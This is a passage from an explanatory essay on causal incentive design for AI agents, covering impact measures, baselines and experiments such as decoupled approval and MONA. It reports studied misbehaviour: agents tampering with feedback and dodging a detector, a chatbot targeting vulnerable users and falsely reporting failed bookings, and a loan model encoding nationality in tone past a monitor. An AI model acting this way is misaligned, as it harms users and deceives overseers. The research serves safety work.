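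The evidence that a user's opinions are stable also has to come from optimised behaviour, because random behaviour can miss the content that would change them. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user whose present opinions make her most interested in the content that would radicalise her. Suppose there is one such video among 1,000. If a tester shows her ten videos chosen at random, there is a 1 percent chance that she sees it, so her opinions will probably look stable. A recommender with a path-specific objective will show it to her first, because she is most likely to click on it given her present opinions. This changes her opinions even though the recommender isn't optimising to change them.

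Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for systems that can be isolated, such as the memory that holds a reward function, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences. The first case is more convincing, because an agent with other goals will seldom overwrite a particular block of memory by chance. Political preferences have withstood many influences that pull in different directions, but that is little evidence that they would withstand one widely used recommender that pulls in the same direction every day. Holtman also observes that if all the available posts would change a reader's mind, her mind will change however the system chooses among them.

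### Impact incentives

Carey defines a second kind of incentive that includes side effects. It compares what happens to a variable W when the agent behaves optimally with what would have happened under a baseline policy π′. There is an impact incentive on W if, for every optimal policy π,

δ(W_π(ε), W_π′(ε)) > c

under at least some background conditions ε. Here W_π(ε) is the value W takes under policy π in those conditions, δ measures the distance between two values, and c is a threshold that the designer chooses. The definition doesn't ask whether the agent benefits from the change in W, only whether optimal behaviour brings it about.

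In the version of the mace game where purchases depend on skills, suppose the baseline is an opponent with a longsword, and the distance is 1 if the player's rankings differ from those under the baseline and 0 if they don't. The only optimal choice is the mace, which changes every player's rankings, so the distance is always 1. The algorithm therefore has an impact incentive on rankings for any threshold below 1, although its instrumental control incentive is zero.

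More diagrams admit an impact incentive than an instrumental control incentive. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on W if a path leads from the decision through W to utility. It admits an impact incentive on W if W and some utility node are both downstream of the decision, even if no path joins them. Carey proves the impact criterion by cases. If W isn't downstream, it is the same under every policy. If no utility node is downstream, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact relative to itself. If both are downstream, the incentive arises in a model where W and the utility node each copy a decision of 0 or 1. The agent must choose 1 to maximize its utility, which also sets W to 1, whereas a baseline policy that chooses 0 sets W to 0.

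Any agent that can affect its own score has a utility node downstream of its decision, so it can pass the test only for things it can't affect at all. A recommender fails the test for its users' opinions under both ordinary and path-specific rewards. The concept is useful for describing what path-specific objectives don't prevent, but the graph will rarely rule out the problem for an agent that deals with people.

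An agent can have an impact even when there is no impact incentive. With the two swords and the path-specific score, both opponents are optimal. There is no impact incentive because one of them is the baseline, but an algorithm that breaks ties at random will still mislead half of the players.

### Penalising influence itself

If an agent can change something without a motive, designers could give it a motive not to. An impact measure subtracts a penalty from the agent's utility U when W moves away from its baseline value:

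U − λ δ(W_π, W_π′)

The number λ sets how heavily influence is penalised. In the mace game, the longsword scores 5 and the mace scores 20 − λ, so any λ above 15 makes the algorithm choose the longsword. This works whether purchases depend on skills or on rankings, because the penalty applies to the player's actual rankings after an actual match, and the algorithm never has to predict how a hypothetical player would behave.

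But the designers have to know to set the penalty above 15. At 10, the algorithm still chooses the mace and accepts the penalty. The penalty also puts rankings back on a path to utility, so the agent regains an instrumental control incentive over them, now to keep them near the baseline. Carey recommends an impact measure when designers know how a variable should behave and want the agent to defend it, for example by suppressing posts from people who are trying to draw a recommender's users into extremism. If designers are worried only about manipulation by the recommender itself, and are happy for users to discover new interests, he recommends a path-specific objective.

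The designer also has to decide how to measure distance. Measuring it for each person requires knowing what that person would have been like under the baseline, which nobody can observe. Carey suggests avoiding this by comparing probability distributions, since experiments can estimate those. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ_w P_π(w) log₂ [P_π(w) / P_π′(w)]

which is zero when the two distributions are the same.

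The reversing robot is relevant here too. Suppose 100 people are undecided about a tax and, if left alone, 50 would come to support it and 50 to oppose it.

| What the agent does | People whose final view it changes | Divergence from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 bits |
| Turns the 50 future opponents into supporters | 50 | 1 bit |
| Reverses everybody | 100 | 0 bits |

An agent with this penalty could reverse the opinion that each of the 100 people would otherwise have formed, without being penalized. Carroll and colleagues define influence in a similar way, by comparing the distribution of a person's successive reward functions under the agent's policy with their distribution under inaction. Because this measure records the whole sequence, it detects an agent that reverses opinions people already hold. It doesn't detect this agent, because everybody starts out undecided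 and each sequence is as common with the agent as without it.

### Compared with what?

An impact measure needs a baseline, and each of the obvious choices causes trouble.

One baseline for measuring an agent's influence is the starting state. Suppose a news app loses 4 points of reward if a reader's opinion of a policy differs from the one she began with. She is about to change her mind after a talk with her sister. The app can prevent this by choosing its articles carefully, which loses it only 1 point in clicks. It does so and ends up 3 points better off. The penalty was meant to stop the app from interfering with her opinions, but here it gives the app a reason to interfere.

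Another baseline is the way things would have been if the agent had never acted. The app then has no reason to resist changes that would have happened anyway, but an agent may gain by undoing its own good work. Suppose an assistant gets 10 points when it helps a smoker quit in March, and loses 4 if in December she differs from how she would have been without it. The assistant ends up with 6 points if she stays off cigarettes, but 10 if it tempts her back to smoking in November.

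A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It removes both of these motives, but it can miss delayed effects. Suppose the assistant signs the user up for a newsletter that starts next month. The next day, she is the same as if it had done nothing, so it receives no penalty. Once the newsletters start, doing nothing means they keep coming, so the assistant has no reason to cancel them. Designers want to penalise delayed effects without rewarding an agent for offsetting its own actions, but with these baselines, doing better on one means doing worse on the other.

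The choice of baseline can even restore an agent's incentive to avoid being switched off. Some impact measures penalise changes in what the agent could achieve, instead of changes in the world. If such a measure uses the agent's present situation as the baseline, it heavily penalises the agent for letting somebody switch it off, because the agent can achieve almost nothing afterwards.

Carroll and colleagues rely on an inaction policy in their definitions, but acknowledge that inaction can be hard to define in practice. If a video site shows its visitors nothing, for example, they will go elsewhere and see other videos. Carroll and colleagues advise more caution about influence where inaction is hardest to define.

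### Why a useful agent can't have zero influence

Designers could forbid influence altogether instead of deciding how heavily to penalize it. Carroll and colleagues examine an objective under which the agent may satisfy people's current preferences only if those preferences still develop exactly as they would have without the agent. In most of their examples, the best policy under this rule is to do nothing.

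Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning a person's reward function also pick up her moods, beliefs and appetites. After she has eaten breakfast she doesn't want another one, so a learned model of her preferences changes when an assistant serves breakfast. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in her reward function, but it is difficult to separate from changes that should. If such a model were used to enforce a strict ban on changing her preferences, the assistant couldn't serve her breakfast or tell her anything that affects what she wants. Some systems, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are also meant to change people.

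Without any restriction, however, influence is the normal result of planning far enough ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove this for settings where a person has two possible reward functions and the agent can irreversibly move her from the first to the second. Suppose the agent scores each moment by what she wants at the time. If the average reward per step is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it, every optimal policy changes her once the horizon is long enough, because the agent has time to recover any reward lost at first.

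Judging everything by what the person wants in the end is even worse, because it ignores her earlier objections. In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. The assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries works better than encouraging her to eat well. It supports her old habits, and Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request.

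### Influence that every self would accept

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that permits some influence without requiring designers to define which kinds are legitimate. They call a policy π unambiguously desirable if, for every reward function θ that the person could come to have,

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop)

where EU_θ is expected utility by the standard of θ, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass, the agent picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some θ without being worse for another. Suppose Alice could have two reward functions, one from when she made her request and one from after she has gone back to fast food.

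| Policy | Value to the earlier Alice | Value to the later Alice | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Refuse to order fast food | 5 | −2 | No |
| Soothe her worries and order it | −5 | 6 | No |
| Find healthy versions of food she likes | 3 | 1 | Yes |

The assistant finds healthy versions of the food she likes, and if it can't, it does nothing. Carroll and colleagues say that inaction may be the only policy that passes in many domains, and that this may be a reason to reconsider whether to build the system.

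This is the most attractive of their objectives, because it protects every version of the person from being worse off in expectation than if the system didn't exist. But there is a version for every reward function the agent could give her, including those she never has, so the better an agent is at changing people, the less it may do for them. For example, if a more persuasive assistant could make Alice hate healthy food in any form, the objective would rule out the only helpful policy in the table, even if she never came to hate it.

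The rule also constrains an expectation, but it sets a minimum instead of fixing a value. A policy worth 2 to both Alices in nine weeks out of ten and −8 in the tenth averages 1 for each of them, so it passes.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula of this kind can settle which influence is acceptable, because very different situations can be modelled with the same numbers. In their example, Bob objects strongly to his first conspiracy theory and welcomes all the later ones, which seems a clear case of harmful influence. But suppose instead that Bob dreads exercise and rates his first session at −100, then comes to love it and rates each later one at 100. The rewards and the effects of the agent's actions are identical, yet many people would want the agent to encourage him. To treat the two cases differently, a designer has to supply a judgement about conspiracy theories and exercise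 that the model doesn't contain.

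## What happens when these ideas are tried on trained systems?

The incentive theorems describe an agent that already maximises its objective. A neural network's behaviour comes from training, so it also depends on the training algorithm, what the network happens to try and how it generalises. Several groups have trained systems in settings where influencing people or feedback would improve performance on the objective, some with the relevant causal path cut and some with it left open.

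### An incentive that depends on the training algorithm

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that changing the training algorithm can reveal an incentive even when the reward stays the same. The paper studied systems that change their own future inputs, as a recommender does when it changes its users. It defines an incentive as "present" if some behaviour would improve performance, and "revealed" if a learner with enough capacity and training would learn that behaviour.

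In their simplest test, an agent plays repeatedly against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that counts only its immediate reward should therefore always defect. Here the designers want that, since the agent should not invest in its own future inputs.

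Ordinary training on immediate rewards almost always produced defectors. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains a population of learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner still optimized only its immediate reward, but large populations often ended up cooperating. Learners that had cooperated earlier had higher scores at selection, so the algorithm copied them.

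Cooperation appeared even when selection followed every move, before cooperating could raise later rewards. The likely explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous move, and so tends to have a higher reward. To check this, the researchers ran Q-learning on immediate rewards with no population. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. While it is mostly cooperating, its estimate for cooperation moves towards 0, and while it is mostly defecting, its estimate for defection moves towards −1/2. Cooperation then looks better, although defecting gives 1/2 more reward after either previous move. Because the agent simply averages rewards, its estimates don't separate what a move causes from what it indicates about the previous move, which is the mistake behind managing the news.

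The proposed remedy, context swapping, cuts the path from a learner's move to its own next score by letting another learner collect the benefit. In the simple tests it brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary training, though with ten learners and selection at every step, they still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. Context swapping didn't work well in the recommender simulation that researchers later used to test path-specific objectives. Population-based training made users' interests there change faster and further. But only recommenders above 60 percent accuracy changed users more than ordinarily trained ones of the same accuracy did, so a test on a weaker recommender would have missed the incentive.

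These experiments test the assumption, made when designers draw a causal influence diagram, that they know which rewards the system is being optimised for. They don't test a theorem about such diagrams. A diagram of the one-step agent has no path from its move through later states to utility. Population-based training adds such a path without changing the reward function.

### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

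In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) remove a causal path inside the learning algorithm. Their agents collect apples in a simulated 3D world and receive feedback as a score encoded by the distance between two blocks in that world, so an agent can raise its score by pushing a block.

One partial remedy is to have the agent maximise an overseer's immediate approval, as in the later method MONA. The agent then has no reason to travel to the blocks, but it still grabs one if its normal route passes by. Decoupled approval also has the agent draw two actions independently from its policy, carry out one and receive feedback on the other. Training adjusts only the probability of the action that received feedback.

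Suppose an agent works or tampers with equal probability. The overseer scores working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives.

| Feedback | Average score for working | Average score for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| On the action taken | 1 | 10 |
| On a separate draw | 6 | 5 |
| On a separate draw, if tampering raises only the scores for tampering | 1 | 5 |

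In the second row, the extra 10 points arrive equally often for both actions, so working comes out ahead by 1, which is the true difference. The general proof for policy-gradient training, which makes well-scored actions more probable, takes one line:

E[(δ + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

Here k is the action the feedback is about, δ is the overseer's score for it, c is the amount tampering adds, and ∇log π(k) is the direction that makes k more probable. The last factor is always zero because probabilities must sum to 1. The step is valid only because c is independent of k. The chess agent gained by raising a covariance, and decoupling sets the corresponding covariance to zero.

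The proof does not cover the actions in the third row, which Uesato and colleagues call "self-aggrandizing". A chatbot that convinces its user that flattery is kind raises only her score for flattery. The researchers suspect that decoupling could still work if the agent seldom takes these actions. In the example, training favors working over tampering as long as the probability of tampering is below 0.1, so the result depends on the agent's initial probability of tampering.

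| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval rows are for policy-gradient agents, and most figures average only two training runs. The last agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6 percent is presumably the rate of accidental collisions. Decoupled approval matches that rate, so it seems to have removed the motive but not the side effects, as the theory predicts.

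Using the detector gave worse results than using no detector. It detected every episode of tampering by an ordinary agent that wasn't used to train it. But an agent trained against the detector learned to shift the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

This experiment is close to a direct test of the theory, since the researchers ran the same algorithm that the proof covers. But the overseer's scores came from a network trained on the true rewards, not from a fallible person. And although a decoupled agent gets no credit for corrupting its feedback, it doesn't protect that feedback either.

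### Chatbots trained on user ratings

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a training setup that let a model get better ratings by influencing the user. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with ordinary safety training, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In a therapy setting, for example, the model encouraged violence or drug use in users who rated encouragement highly.

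The researchers then made only 2 percent of the therapy users receptive to encouragement of harmful habits, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to use background details in the conversation to tell the groups apart. It encouraged those habits in the 2 percent and behaved properly with everyone else.

Simple numbers show why. Suppose a reply that suits the user's way of rating earns 1 and any other reply earns 0.

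| Replies | Average reward | Vulnerable users who get harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 | 0% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.02 | 100% |
| Tailored to each user | 1.00 | 100% |

Tailoring improves the average reward by only 0.02, but it changes how the model treats every vulnerable user. Williams and colleagues found that the model trained with 2 percent vulnerable users scored no differently from the original on standard benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). These benchmarks average over prompts that mostly lack the cues the model responds to. The harm depends on which user gets which reply, and averaging over replies discards that information.

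Two remedies also had disappointing results. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 percent of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than before. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better overall but backfired in a setting where the model had to book tickets with a faulty tool. The model trained without the filter learned to say that a failed booking had gone through, while the one trained with it learned to talk users out of travelling.

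The experiment tests no causal remedy, but its settings show where one could help. In the therapy setting, the model gives one reply to a user who already wants encouragement. Holding her preferences at their original values or training on one step at a time would leave the harmful reply just as highly rewarded. In another setting, users are unsure whether to try something risky, and the model's advice affects what they do and therefore how they rate it later. A path-specific objective could hold the user's decision at its default and remove the reward the model gets from influencing it.

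All the users were simulated, and the researchers concede that the setting with the risky choice is unrealistic because the simulated users enjoy the harmful action. But their argument only requires that a small share of real users reward harmful replies, which is easy to believe.

### One-step training with an overseer's approval

MONA, the Google DeepMind method described earlier, cuts every path through later steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in two settings besides the programming task.

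In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model reviews invented loan applications. It rewrites each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the applicant based on the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the right answer, while cash flow predicts the right answer only 70 percent of the time.

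With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. In one application, a teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was Welsh, the summary presented her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it emphasised how little she had left. The monitor detected almost nothing, and average penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both training methods.

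To find out what the decisions depended on, the researchers switched the nationality in the applications and kept the correct answers the same. The ordinary model's score dropped sharply, while the MONA model's score didn't change. The summaries alone would have been weak evidence, because their tone also varies when a model's decisions don't depend on nationality.

The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and the ordinary model scored higher. MONA lowers measured reward, though here the designers would gladly accept the loss.

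The second setting is a small grid where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports final rates for a neural network in this grid, using data released with the original MONA paper. With ordinary training, the network blocked the camera in 91.5 percent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA, it blocked the camera in 0 percent and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent.

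That result used approval computed from a policy that already behaved as intended. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval, a one-step agent performed the task less reliably. Letting the agent plan a few more steps ahead restored its performance. With a suitable horizon it still didn't block the camera, but with longer horizons it started blocking it again.

The source of the approval matters more than its precision. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model used the summary to finish the job, and the copy's score served as the approval for that summary. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later self, but it learned to convey nationality to the frozen copy through the summary's tone. Computing approval from an outcome lets that outcome shape what the agent learns, which one-step training had prevented.

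Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the loss in performance can be small. If approval equals the future reward that an expert would earn, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If it equals the future reward under the best possible policy, the agent is optimal. But real overseers can't supply approval that accurate. In 2016, for example, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have rated it poorly, so a MONA agent would probably never have learned it. The researchers advise against using MONA on today's systems and propose it for much more capable ones.

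One-step training does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the programming task, a model can still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Still, MONA is the most direct test of incentive theory on language models among the studies here. The researchers drew the diagram, removed the paths and then used an intervention to check one of the resulting behaviours.

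### Follow-ups from 2026

Heath also tried replacing the ideal approval in the camera grid with simple classifiers trained to recognise intended behaviour and camera-blocking. The best version never blocked the camera, but it did the task properly in only 11.9 percent of episodes. Most settings had a single training run, and the longest lasted 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that usually fails has had little opportunity to cheat, as Heath acknowledges, so the lack of camera-blocking is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

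*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) implements a version of the design, mentioned earlier, in which an agent judges its plans by its present values. When a reward differs noticeably from what the agent's learned model predicts, the method trains two copies of the agent, one with the new experience and one without. It simulates how each copy would behave and scores both by the agent's current estimates. The agent learns from the experience only if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other.

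In one version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid, diamonds are worth 1 per step and rocks −1, but a switch makes the agent observe a reward of 10 for rocks. A copy of the agent trained on that experience pushes rocks, which the agent's current estimates still score at −1, so the agent discards it. Across four grids and three simulated robots, with ten runs each, the method performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while ordinary learners exploited the false reward.

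Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the estimated scores are within ε of the truth, no accepted experience lowers the copy's true return by more than 2ε. Keeping ε small requires initial data free of cheating and can also require a good causal model. In another grid, where a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered, the method worked only when its simulator tracked the real tomatoes. The method cuts the path from a corrupted reward through the agent's future values to its behaviour. It compares two imagined futures, but it doesn't define the goal by what would have happened without the agent.

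A search found no experiments that trained a language model on a path-specific or counterfactual objective. In the closest experiment, Hudson described such a goal in a prompt. The evidence on causal objectives for language models therefore comes mainly from MONA, which cuts off the whole future rather than singling out a delicate part of it.

### How a trained network differs from the optimal agent

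An optimal agent in a causal influence diagram does whatever its objective rewards most. One run of the loan experiment accidentally tested how far this holds for a trained network. The researchers had reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the model gained by stating the applicant's nationality openly, but it kept hiding the nationality in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training began. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, and this one hardly ever tried stating nationality openly.

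Networks can also fail to learn a strategy that would earn more reward. In an auction game that the MONA team built, two models could have taken turns winning at very low prices. They occasionally tried this and earned more when they did, but still settled on ordinary bidding. Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps and saw no more manipulation than with one or two, although theory would predict more. They attribute this to unstable training. A safe result from a weak learner may therefore disappear when the learner improves, as happened with the 60 percent threshold in the recommender simulation.

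The details of the learning algorithm also affect tampering. Uesato and colleagues ran a Q-learning version of decoupled approval with and without a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. The feedback was identical, but the agent tampered in 12 percent of episodes with the correction and 19 percent without it. A diagram of the objective would not show this difference, so they prove their results about the learning algorithm, step by step, instead of assuming a utility function.

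The harmful habits in the user-rating experiment also often carried over to settings in which the model hadn't trained. Cutting a path in one training environment stops that environment from reinforcing manipulation, but the network may have learned the habit elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes only the incentive that comes from reinforcement learning.

Asking a trained model for its reasons doesn't establish what its goals are. Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although training had never rewarded written reasoning. They leave open whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its reply.

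Interventions on the trained model, such as the nationality switch, are more informative. Williams and colleagues similarly gave the model two conversations that differed only in how the user's character was described. The model gave harmful encouragement in one and sound advice in the other. This kind of test exposes targeting that the benchmarks missed, provided the tester thinks to vary the trait that the model responds to.
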